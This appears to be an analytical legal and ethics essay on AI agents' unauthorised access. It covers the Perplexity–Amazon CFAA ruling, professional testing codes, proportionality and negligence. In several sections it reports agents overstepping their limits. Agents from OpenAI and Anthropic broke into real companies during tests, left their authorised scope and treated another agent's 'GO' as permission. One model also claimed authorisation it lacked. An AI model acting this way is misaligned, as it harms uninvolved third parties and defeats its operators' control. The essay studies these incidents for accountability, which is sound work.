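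On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, relying on *Power Ventures*, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case awaits trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

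The appeal depended on how the Assistant works. Suppose a user asks it to find some batteries on Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and return an instruction about where to go next. The browser on the user's computer follows the instruction and requests the next page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. This is the usual loop of model and scaffold, with the model on Perplexity's machines and the scaffold on the user's. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer.

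On 4 August 2026 a panel of three judges lifted the injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that they took from *Van Buren* that accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a folder or database. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which the judges read as a person, including a company. They wrote that the Assistant, "however advanced" it currently is, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and decided that the customer was the one using it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the judges did not think that this alone amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

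*Power Ventures* still stands after this decision. In that case, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court assumed without discussion that this was access. Two permissions are still required, but only of someone who has accessed the system. The judges thought that Perplexity probably had not, so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made any access unauthorised.

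The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking the law by entering Amazon's systems, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. They reached the same result under the California statute, although it defines access more broadly.

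The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

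### Whose visit is it?

The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, considers the ruling right both legally and technically. Users operate the browser, and their own computers contact Amazon. The group also advises programmers who build new ways of using websites, and it says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully them. If Amazon had won, a website could have turned such a programmer's product into a hacking tool just by objecting to it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without Apple itself visiting the shop's website.

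The comparison with Safari is weakened by how little the user knows about what the Assistant will do. Someone who lets a browser fill in her address knows what it will type, but if she asks the Assistant for batteries, she doesn't know which pages it will open, and Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon argued for this reason that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Judge Eric Tung, who later joined the ruling for Perplexity, raised a similar possibility at the hearing. Stockopedia reported him as saying that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's servers. On that description, the case is very close to *Power Ventures*.

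The ruling also gives great weight to where the browser runs. Wu points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent uses its own virtual computer instead of the customer's. A shopper might make the same request, and the shop might receive the same clicks, but they would come from the provider's machine. The judges left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could be the one that enters the shop's system. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they do not go through the user's computer. It is hard to see why the choice of computer should matter to a shop that wants to keep agents out, or to a customer who wants to send one in.

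In its petition for reconsideration, Amazon mainly objected that website owners could no longer set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents may enter their secure systems". Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, takes this concern seriously because Amazon had made its wishes clear and server operators need some legal power to fend off hostile visitors. But he expects them to claim more power than they need. If every site can set legally binding conditions on how people visit, ordinary users may incur serious liability without realising it. He also asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's customers, since Amazon can sue them if they are the ones accessing its site.

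Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, but Wu finds nothing in the court record to suggest that it has closed any. Wu also notes that Amazon has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' sites. A rule that let any site use the threat of federal hacking law to exclude any agent would apply to Buy for Me too.

Wu proposes that authorisation should depend on whom the agent is acting for. Courts would presume that a provider whose agent follows a user's instructions inherits that user's authorisation, wherever the software runs. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which a person acting on another's behalf may do only what the other asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A website's operator could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes. For example,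 if Perplexity used a customer's login to gather data for a separate commercial project, it would need its own permission.

The presumption would treat Comet and ChatGPT Agent alike when they do the same job, which is an improvement. It would also give the provider a reason not to exploit its customers' logins. However, the website's owner never sees what the user asked for, so the owner may have to sue to find out whether the provider departed from the request. Wu answers that the owner can examine the provider's requests on the website's servers, and that the parties can establish the rest when they exchange evidence.

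Wu would also excuse Comet's disguise. He argues that the customer's login stayed valid throughout and that Amazon objected only to her choice of software, much as a police department might object to the purpose of a search. This goes further than *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court did not decide whether a block of that kind counts as a gate. Power Ventures lost its case after getting around such a block.

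Wu's exception also fails to cover an agent that goes wrong without serving its provider. Suppose a customer asks an agent for batteries. The agent cannot find any, so it breaks into the shop's stock database to look there. The provider gains nothing from this, so the presumption gives the agent only the authorisation the customer had, and she had none for the database. On this view she has accessed it without authorisation, although she asked only for batteries. She would have to argue in her defence that she did not intend the access.

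### An agent that the laboratory runs itself

The security tests of 2026 involved no customer. OpenAI chose the ExploitGym tasks, ran the agents and provided the computers from which they got onto the internet. If an agent is a tool and only a person can access a computer, then OpenAI is the most likely person to have accessed Hugging Face's servers, because a company counts as a person under the CFAA. Perplexity could point to a user who had asked for the visit and whose own computer made it. OpenAI has no such user. Its agents routed part of the attack through other people's accounts and applications, but the owners had not asked them to do anything.

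If OpenAI was the one who entered, it clearly had no authorisation, because neither Hugging Face nor the users whose credentials the agents had found had given it permission. Wu's presumption would not help either, because OpenAI had set the agents' task for its own purposes and had no right of entry to pass on to them. The same goes for Anthropic's runs, although a court might ask whether Irregular, which helped build the exercises, was also using the tool.

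All this is an inference from a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The judges were estimating who would probably win, and they limited their holding to the evidence available early in the case. Courts in other parts of the United States do not have to follow them. It also helps the laboratories that Comet's users told the Assistant to go to Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI told an agent to go to Hugging Face. A court might decide that people enter a system through a tool only when they send the tool there. That would mean nobody accessed Hugging Face, which would be a strange conclusion because the attack ran code on its servers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), which discusses the ruling alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, takes it to mean that a person does the accessing and that the challenge is to find out which one. Even if a court identified that person, the CFAA would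 also require the access to be intentional.

The roles were different in the UK institute's test. AISI set the task and gave the agents internet access, while Anthropic supplied the model. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, AISI is in the position of the customer and Anthropic is closer to Perplexity. A British court could approach the question differently, because the offence in the 1990 Act depends on who caused a computer to perform a function in order to gain access, and less on whose machine sent the final request. The Act also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, so identifying who caused it would not be enough for a conviction.

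### Whether agents keep to a scope

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents had no written scope to follow. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, examined what happens when there is one. They recruited forty people and matched them in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use a language model. These participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network, with the same list of permitted targets.

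The 20 people who worked with a model reported an average of 15.3 valid security findings, against 5.6 for the 20 who worked without one. But 15 of those with a model also took at least one action outside the scope, compared with two of those without.

| Condition | People who left the scope | Out-of-scope actions | Median per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a language model | 15 of 20 | 505 | 5.5 |
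| Without one | 2 of 20 | 8 | 0 |

Four people account for 87% of the 505 actions. When Yu and colleagues left out those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 people with a model had still gone outside the scope, compared with two of the 16 without one. Some of this difference may arise because a model lets a tester try far more things in eight hours, and the study counted violations per person rather than as a share of everything each person tried. The study also used only one model and one network. Since the network was isolated, the forbidden machines did not belong to real strangers.

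The recordings show how the agents went outside their authorised scope. One participant asked for a connection test on two permitted parts of the network. The agent discovered a third part that was off limits and tested it too, without asking. In another run, the agent refused to touch networks outside the authorised list, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in that run.

A third participant picked an option from a list the agent had drawn up, and the option happened to involve a forbidden network. The agent treated the choice as authorisation and carried on, even after it recognised that the network was not in the original scope. But a tester cannot widen a scope the client has set. OpenAI's agent made a similar mistake when it accepted another agent's "GO" as permission to attack Hugging Face.

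Human supervision may have reduced out-of-scope attempts, but it did not prevent them. Yu and colleagues also let the same model work alone for eight hours, and it made 73 out-of-scope attempts, a higher count than for 16 of the 20 people who worked with it. One run is too few to show whether that is typical. They separately surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, who could each name up to two frequent problems with language models. Of the 60 who usually hand the whole job to the model, 43% named straying beyond the scope or other safety limits, compared with at most 26% in any group that delegates less.

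Part of the reason may be that instructions have less effect the longer an agent works. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It restarted the model close to the points where Mythos 5 had acted harmfully and inserted a message limiting the model to the systems and accounts named in its task.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
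|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next step | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns is very little in a run of almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The percentages describe a model that was already well into an attack when the reminder came, so they may not apply to one that has a clear scope from the start. Anthropic's newer tests come closer to that situation and include a practice task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. In the capture-the-flag replication, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

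Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one, responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to signs that the company was real. In replays from that run, it acted against the company's website about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost no difference. A notice on the website saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. When the operator's message prohibited access, the rate fell to zero.

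Unprompted, the model questioned who owned the website or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of the replays. When asked directly whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. These questions were leading, so the answers are poor evidence of what the model believed during the attack. But they suggest that asking an agent to name the person who gave it permission is more useful than asking whether it has permission.

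Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope with software rather than with an instruction in the prompt. A program can compare each of the agent's commands with the list of permitted targets, or a gateway can block traffic to every other address. Either safeguard would have stopped the agent that entered the third part of the practice network, but it would not have protected the pharmacy, because the clinic's manager had put the pharmacy's machine on the list.

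## What professional codes and proportionality ask of human testers

Even with a correct list of targets, a penetration tester has to use her own judgement for much of the test. The clinic's list may include the booking database without specifying whether she may copy patients' names to prove she got in, or what she should do if the database turns out to belong to somebody else. Professional codes and the terms of the test cover some of these questions. For the others, she has to judge whether the harm an action might do is proportionate to its purpose.

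### What a tester owes

CREST, an industry body registered in the UK, accredits security companies and certifies individual testers. Certificate holders sign its *Code of Conduct* (2026), which CREST reissued in June, and member companies agree to a separate *Code of Conduct* (2024). ISC2, an association best known for its CISSP certificate, has a much shorter code of ethics. The rules of engagement set out the details of each test, and NIST's 2008 guide to security testing includes a template for them.

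Permission must be in writing. A CREST company must document the whole scope, including any exclusions and the location of the work, and should assess the risks before starting. The tester must make sure a contract covers the job and must stay within its scope. NIST's template adds the addresses of the target machines, the test hours, the equipment the testers will use and the people to call if something breaks. The leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client both sign it, so that each knows what they are accountable for. They cannot authorise an attack on anything the client does not control.

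CREST requires certificate holders to accept only work they are qualified to do and to ask a qualified colleague about anything beyond their abilities. It expects them to evaluate new tools and to understand fully what a tool will do to the environment where they use it. They must check that the people they supervise are competent and take responsibility for those people's actions as well as their own. They must object in writing if a client or employer asks for something illegal or unethical.

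CREST requires testers to use appropriate methods but does not specify how far they may go to prove that a flaw is real. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, set a more exact rule in a 2020 template that federal agencies use to tell outside researchers how they may test public systems. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists. They must not copy data out, set up lasting access or use one machine to reach the next, and if they come across personal data they must stop and tell the agency. To prove that a database is open, a researcher might record its name and the number of rows without reading them. A paying client can agree to much more, and penetration testers often move from machine to machine to show how far an attacker could get.

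The tester must also keep all information about the client confidential and may not reuse data from one job in another. Under NIST's template, the two sides agree beforehand on how the testers will store, send and destroy the data they collect, and on when to halt the test. CREST requires its companies to define a procedure for departures from the assignment and requires testers to know it.

Neither CREST code has a rule specifically for a tester who discovers she has accessed a third party's system. The certificate holders' code defines testing as actions on a client's systems. It recommends reporting serious vulnerabilities to the system's owner, who may be the client, and trying to prevent further exploitation, but this advice concerns flaws found during legitimate work. The companies' code comes closer because members must ensure that responsible corrective action follows when a problem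 arises, even if the action is "beyond the Company's responsibility".

The ISC2 code of ethics ranks duties to society above duties to clients. When its four canons conflict, they apply in this order: protecting society and its infrastructure, acting honestly and legally, serving clients and employers, and protecting the profession. A certificate holder who learns that her client's test has damaged somebody else's database therefore cannot keep quiet out of loyalty to the client.

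The order also affects who may complain. ISC2 hears complaints only from people who say the conduct injured them. Any member of the public can complain under the first two canons, but only a client or employer can complain about poor service. The pharmacy next to the clinic could therefore bring a complaint, and the tester could lose her certificate. CREST can revoke all of a tester's qualifications, bar her from its examinations and inform third parties. It can also suspend a company and remove it from the CREST website. These penalties do not compensate the pharmacy, and they do not apply to a tester or company that never joined.

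### The four steps of proportionality

German courts developed proportionality as a check on the police, and courts across Europe now use it to review what governments do. It has four steps. The action must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it can advance that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would work as well. Finally, it must be balanced, meaning that the remaining harm is not excessive compared with the benefit. No general law makes a private tester pass all four steps, but taking them in order prevents the common mistake of using a large benefit to excuse a harm that was pointless or easy to avoid.

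Suppose a tester wants to find the flaws in a power plant's control network. Her aim is legitimate and a scan is a suitable way to pursue it, but Happe and colleagues point out that ordinary scanners can have catastrophic effects on such delicate equipment. If she can find the same flaws by scanning a spare controller on a workbench, scanning the live plant is unnecessary. If there is no spare, she and the plant's managers have to decide whether the results would be worth the risk of a shutdown.

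Researchers who study the internet face the same choices without a client. In 2012 an anonymous researcher tried to map the whole internet by logging in to about 420,000 devices whose owners had left them with default passwords or none, and using them to scan the rest. The scanning software ran at low priority to avoid disturbing the devices, and the results were of scientific interest. But the advantage of breaking in was speed, which is a poor reason to enter strangers' devices. Researchers at the University of Southern California had already surveyed the internet's addresses from their own machines, although more slowly, and in 2013 a University of Michigan team released ZMap, which could scan the entire address space from one computer in under 45 minutes.

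The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of medical research to research on computer systems and networks. It keeps the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and adds respect for law and the public interest. Respect for persons covers people whom the research affects even if they are not its subjects, such as the owners of the devices involved. Beneficence requires researchers to assess harms and benefits systematically, reduce the harms, and plan how to respond if something goes wrong. Justice requires them to share the burdens of the research fairly, so they should not pick people just because they are easy to reach. The report is guidance and is not binding by itself.

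Some tests need live systems. In CBEST, British regulators have testers carry out real attacks on banks to find out how well the banks would withstand a capable enemy. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* names four parties: the regulator, a control group inside the bank, a company that studies likely attackers and a company that carries out the attack. Most of the bank's staff do not know about the test, because one purpose is to see whether they notice the attack. Testing on a copy of the network would be safer but would not show whether they do. The control group weighs the risks against the benefits throughout the test and can halt it if a system is in danger.

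The bank's customers have not agreed to the test, although their records are on the systems under attack. Unlike strangers, they benefit directly from a safer bank, the bank must answer to them if their data leaks, and a regulator is involved throughout. Staff can also be targets. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a CREST study of tests like these. Testers can now clone a manager's voice to see whether an employee will break the rules on request. According to the study, such a test needs justification, authorisation and safeguards in proportion to the possible harm to that employee.

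### Why a stranger's loss weighs more

A clinic that agrees to a test can choose a quiet night, back up its data and phone the testers to stop. Afterwards it gets a report on what to fix. If the test takes its booking site down for an hour, that is a risk the clinic chose to take for its own benefit. A pharmacy that never agreed to the test might lose the same hour without any warning, backup or report. The outage can therefore be proportionate for the clinic but not for the pharmacy, even if it costs both the same.

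Adding the clinic's gain to the pharmacy's loss would hide this. The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism because it combines different people's gains and losses as though they belonged to one person. A person may accept pain now for better health later, but that does not entitle a doctor to hurt one patient to improve another's health.

A laboratory could argue that every company has some stake in its tests, because everyone is safer if developers know what a model can do before they release it, and Hugging Face is an obvious target for anyone who misuses the next one. This argument works for small burdens that fall on nearly everybody, such as a few harmless packets from a research scan. It is much less persuasive for a stolen database, because the public shares the benefit while the loss falls on whichever company the agent happens to reach. The victim may learn of a security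 hole, but that doesn't justify the intrusion, since the tester could have offered to look for one. American prosecutors have a lenient policy on good-faith research, but it concerns the researcher's conduct and purpose, which don't change the victim's loss.

### A practice attack that reaches a real company

Anthropic's exercise with the fictional namesake had a legitimate aim, which was to find out what Claude Opus 4.7 could do in an attack. But the flag was on a practice machine, so the real company's database could not contain it. Breaking in was therefore unsuitable even as a way of winning the exercise, regardless of how valuable the exercise was.

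The Hugging Face attack is a little harder to assess because the agents had some reason to look there for solutions. But OpenAI's grader ignored what they found, and an answer stolen from another company would have ruined the measurement, since it would not have shown whether a model could find the weakness in the practice software.

The break-ins taught both laboratories that a model which cannot reach its target may attack a real organisation instead. That was worth knowing before release, but they could have learned it from a fake company on an isolated network. Anthropic has since studied the same behaviour in replays and practice tasks.

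The laboratory decided to run the exercise before any agent acted, so that decision needs its own assessment. Pre-release testing has a legitimate aim and usually serves it. The weak point in Anthropic's exercises was the live connection. The planners believed there was no live connection, so it served no purpose in the test, and nobody can have judged it necessary.

### Do realistic tests need the internet?

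AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. There is a serious argument for this. A criminal with a model can look up documentation, download tools and open accounts. A test that rules these out may underestimate what the model can do, and a developer that trusts the result may release it with weak safeguards. Criminals could then use it to harm far more strangers than any test has.

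The risk on the other side is also substantial. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs, which is too often for the next operator to treat as bad luck.

Much of what an agent needs from the internet can come from a safer source. An operator can copy documentation into the practice network, build an imitation of a public package registry, or allow traffic only to a few sites whose owners have agreed. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard, which suggests many of its tests don't need it. None of these measures is foolproof. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and broke out through the package server, so somebody has to watch an isolated network too.

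A few abilities may show up only on the live internet. A bank test is a better model for testing them than a capture-the-flag exercise, because someone with the power to stop a bank test watches it as it happens. Anthropic, by contrast, generally checked its runs only afterwards.

Supervision makes a test less realistic. Pogorelec reports that waiting for human approval can slow a simulated attack and so affect what it reveals about a bank's defences. CREST recommends recording such changes and accounting for them in the conclusions. A laboratory could likewise run a restricted test and report that the model may be capable of more. The need for realism can justify some supervised internet access, but I don't think it justifies leaving an agent alone online for hours.

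### The same duties with an agent at the keyboard

An agent can compare a target with a list of permitted machines, but it cannot sign the rules of engagement, and a person still has to obtain the client's consent and find out who owns the machines. In Anthropic's exercises the agents had no such list, so the operator had not done the first part of the duty before the agents started.

Competence requirements are harder to apply to AI agents. CREST examines people, and someone who passes will be much the same tester a month later, but an operator who switches to a new model has in effect replaced the tester. Capture-the-flag scores measure the new model's skill, but not whether it would leave a third party's machine alone. CREST also expects testers to fully understand what a new tool will do to the environment where it runs, and nobody can do that for an agent. The operator can reduce the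 uncertainty by trying the agent on a copy of the environment first and limiting what it can reach.

The operator's competence also matters. Happe and colleagues observe that security testers used to train for years, learning the ethics of the trade along with its techniques. Someone with an agent can attack systems without having learned either.

An operator can limit what the agent does to prove a flaw by telling it to count rows instead of copying them, though giving it a read-only password is more reliable than an instruction. Software can also hold back any command that deletes or changes something until a person approves it, but this safeguard depends on the person understanding the command. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on a model's judgement may approve destructive steps.

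Confidentiality is harder to keep with an agent because the scaffold sends what it reads to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. A patient's record may leave the clinic before anyone has decided whether the test needs it. Pogorelec reports that 92% of the 26 providers CREST surveyed, who do the kind of testing that banks undergo, thought that submitting client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval. A stranger whose data an agent reads by mistake has no chance to approve this. The operator must then secure the record of the run, which may contain the stranger's data and also be the best evidence of what happened.

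A human tester can stop work and phone the client. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it concluded that the company it had entered was real, but nobody at Anthropic knew until the search in July, so the company did not hear about it before then either. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to abort its task. An agent's operator has to build a way to stop and a way to alert somebody, and then make sure that a person responds.

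The profession's sanctions are much weaker when the tester is an AI agent. In the clinic example, CREST could take away the lead tester's certificate, if she had one, for signing a list she had not checked. It cannot do this to an agent, which has no certificate or career to lose. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, which may prevent a repetition, as striking off a bad tester does. But striking off one tester also warns the others, and it is hard to see how withdrawing one model would make another more careful. Suspension still works against a company that needs CREST's name to win business, but it has no effect on a laboratory that runs its own tests and sells something else.

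### How new is an agent as a tool?

Happe and colleagues argue that agents combine three traits that, as far as they know, no earlier attack tool combined: nobody can list in advance what an agent will decide to do, its impact is open-ended, and people with little skill can use it. They accept that each trait has precedents. Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails, make unpredictable discoveries but produce only a list of faults. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, put these within reach of many more people, but the user still chooses the attack and the target. In their view, earlier tools' limits in one respect made up for their lack of limits in another, but this is no longer true with agents.

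The claim that the combination of unskilled users and open-ended impact is new seems right for tools, though computer worms come close to being a counterexample. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread to thousands of computers and brought many of them almost to a standstill, apparently without meaning to do damage. By 2001 a young Dutchman with little programming skill could make the Anna Kournikova email worm with a downloaded kit, so the kit and the worm together gave unskilled users open-ended impact. The worm falls short as a counterexample because it followed a fixed script on each computer, which an expert could read to find out what it would do next.

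This argument is less convincing for attacks in general, since anyone can hire a freelance hacker, whose next step is also hard to predict and whose mistakes can spread just as far. Happe and colleagues themselves compare building an agent to teaching students penetration testing. But a freelancer can go to prison, and much of what is new about agents may be that an operator can now get such unpredictable work done without involving anyone else who could be punished for it.

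The incidents of 2026 also suggest that an agent's choices and reach are enough to cause trouble without the third feature, unskilled users. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are about as expert as operators get, but their skill did not make up for what the agents chose to do or how far they could reach. Easy access for beginners may well lead to more incidents, but the first ones did not depend on it.

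Happe and colleagues recommend that a human oversee agents whenever they work outside a contained test environment. This would have done little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which both believed that their tests were contained. Happe and colleagues also recommend that toolmakers publish which actions a scaffold is designed to refuse and which it cannot refuse because the model is unpredictable. This recommendation is more useful here, because an evaluation partner that had to write such a list might have checked whether the agent could reach the internet.

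### What CREST requires when testers use AI

Security companies were already using AI before the incidents. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 69% of 62 surveyed providers in 19 countries used AI in penetration testing, mostly for drafting reports, summarising and analysing data. At a CREST meeting in Abu Dhabi in February, practitioners named unclear liability and weak audit trails among the risks, and one said of the safeguard in use, "The AI guard rail is me."

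Few testers let an agent attack by itself. Pogorelec reports that none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question in CREST's later study allowed AI to test autonomously, while one commercial provider did. Of all respondents, 62% thought autonomous testing needed the client's explicit approval. The samples are small, but they suggest that testers of live banking systems are more cautious with agents than the laboratories were.

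In June 2026 CREST launched nine principles for the use of AI, together with a charter. Under the principles, a company tells clients about relevant uses of AI, keeps records that others can review, protects client data and checks its AI suppliers. The company also keeps agents within the scope agreed with the client, using technical controls as well as procedures. CREST requires "suitably competent personnel" to oversee AI, including autonomous AI, and to step in when necessary. The charter adds no duties to those in the principles. Companies that sign it voluntarily commit to supporting the principles publicly.

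The accreditation standard CREST launched on 28 July is firmer. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, describes two additions to its existing standards: one on how a company governs its use of AI, and an annex on AI in penetration testing. Independent assessors check both. The penetration-testing module is optional, but CREST's chief executive says in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that companies that take it come under CREST's ordinary complaints and discipline processes. Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* reports that ten companies had earned the accreditation by September.

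The public principles do not require a company to name the human who answers for an agent. "Suitably competent personnel" could be one person or a whole department. In its short description of the annex, CREST promises testing that is "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised", but does not identify the supervisor. CREST sends the full standards to anyone who fills in a form, and the annex may be stricter than this description. But CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* also states that individuals need not hold a CREST qualification for their company to become accredited, so the person supervising an agent may have no certificate for CREST to revoke.

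The older rules are more specific. CREST requires a suitably qualified consultant to lead each task in an assignment carried out under its name. A certificate holder is responsible for the "individuals" she supervises. On an ordinary reading, that word does not include software, but she is also responsible for her own decisions, including the decision to start an agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, a scheme for testing government systems. Under the *CHECK Scheme Standard*, a defined person should be accountable for each of three roles, including technical oversight of individual tests.

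An operator could easily borrow this by adding a line to the rules of engagement naming the person in charge of the agent. In the clinic example, that would have settled beforehand whether the lead tester or the junior one was in charge. But naming someone is only useful if that person can do the job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged far more messages than one supervisor could have read in time to stop them.

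## Negligence: what reasonable care requires and who failed to take it

CREST can take away a tester's certificate, but it cannot make her firm pay for the pharmacy's lost record. To get compensation, the pharmacy would normally sue in negligence. It would have to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm took less care than was reasonable, that this caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind.

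No court has yet decided a negligence claim over the break-ins of 2026. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said after Anthropic's disclosure that his company would not go to court "at this time", according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack. Any prediction of who would win must therefore rest on older cases, a number of which involve boats.

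### A duty to a company the laboratory has never heard of

In 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. After drinking some of it, she found what seemed to be the remains of a snail in the bottle, and she later fell ill. She had no contract to sue on, because her friend had paid. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords still let her claim against the manufacturer go ahead. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* treats this passage as the classic statement of the idea.

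The manufacturer owed Donoghue a duty even though it had never heard of her, so a laboratory can owe a duty to a company its agent attacks even if it has never heard of that company. It is enough that the laboratory should have had such companies in mind. An agent that is good at breaking into computers, has its usual filters off and has been told to attack is an obvious danger to anyone whose machines it can reach.

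A laboratory could object that this would mean owing a duty to everybody on the internet. The House of Lords faced a smaller version of the problem in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Boys from a young offenders' institution who were camping on an island slipped away while the officers in charge were asleep. They took one yacht and damaged another. The judges held that the officers could owe a duty to the owner of the damaged yacht, partly because anyone could see that boys escaping from an island would try to take a boat. One judge, Lord Diplock, limited the duty to people with property near the place of escape. Distance cannot limit the duty in this way online, where an agent can reach a company in Singapore as easily as one across the street. But the laboratory can protect all these companies at once by closing the connection, so the size of the group does not make the duty much harder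 to meet.

The duty is much narrower for purely economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to one's person or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry-dock company damaged a steamship's propeller, and the firm chartering the ship couldn't use the ship during repairs. The US Supreme Court rejected the firm's claim because the propeller belonged to somebody else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit of its borrower. The court feared that one mistake could make accountants liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited sums.

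Ramakrishnan thinks these rules produce bad results for AI agents. He imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. Someone who loses money by trusting the parrot cannot sue the trader. Under the same rules, a developer that carelessly releases an agent which defrauds people would owe the victims nothing, though few people would see the two cases as alike.

His remedy is to require developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as breaking into a database. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge pointed out that the loss was purely economic. The majority considered it important that the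 bank allegedly knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. OpenAI is in a somewhat similar position, because in May its staff had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission.

The proposed duty would need to be adjusted somewhat to fit the break-ins of 2026, because OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. Ramakrishnan would also hold other companies in the chain, such as a testing firm that fails to notice a model's bad tendencies, to a lighter duty that only gross negligence or recklessness would breach. He suggests that non-profit safety testers might owe no duty at all. An evaluation partner whose own practice network lets a model out has a weaker claim to special treatment, because it created the danger itself.

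### Weighing a precaution against the risk

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. American lawyers often explain this with a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew loosened a row of barges in New York harbour while fetching another barge. The row drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of the barges, the *Anna C*. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

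Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is at fault if B is less than P times L. The owner of the barge *Anna C* was trying to recover its own loss, and Hand applied this test to decide that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. He added that the risk varies with time and place, so a barge needs more attention when a storm is coming or the harbour is crowded.

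Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. Suppose, using invented sums, that each incident did $1 million of damage, and that checking every network path beforehand would have cost $200,000 and prevented all three.

| | All 141,006 runs | Per run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the check (P × L) | $3,000,000 | about $21 |
| Cost of the check (B) | $200,000 | about $1.40 |

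On these figures, Anthropic should have made the check. That would still be true if each incident had done only $100,000 of damage, or if the check could have prevented only one incident in ten.

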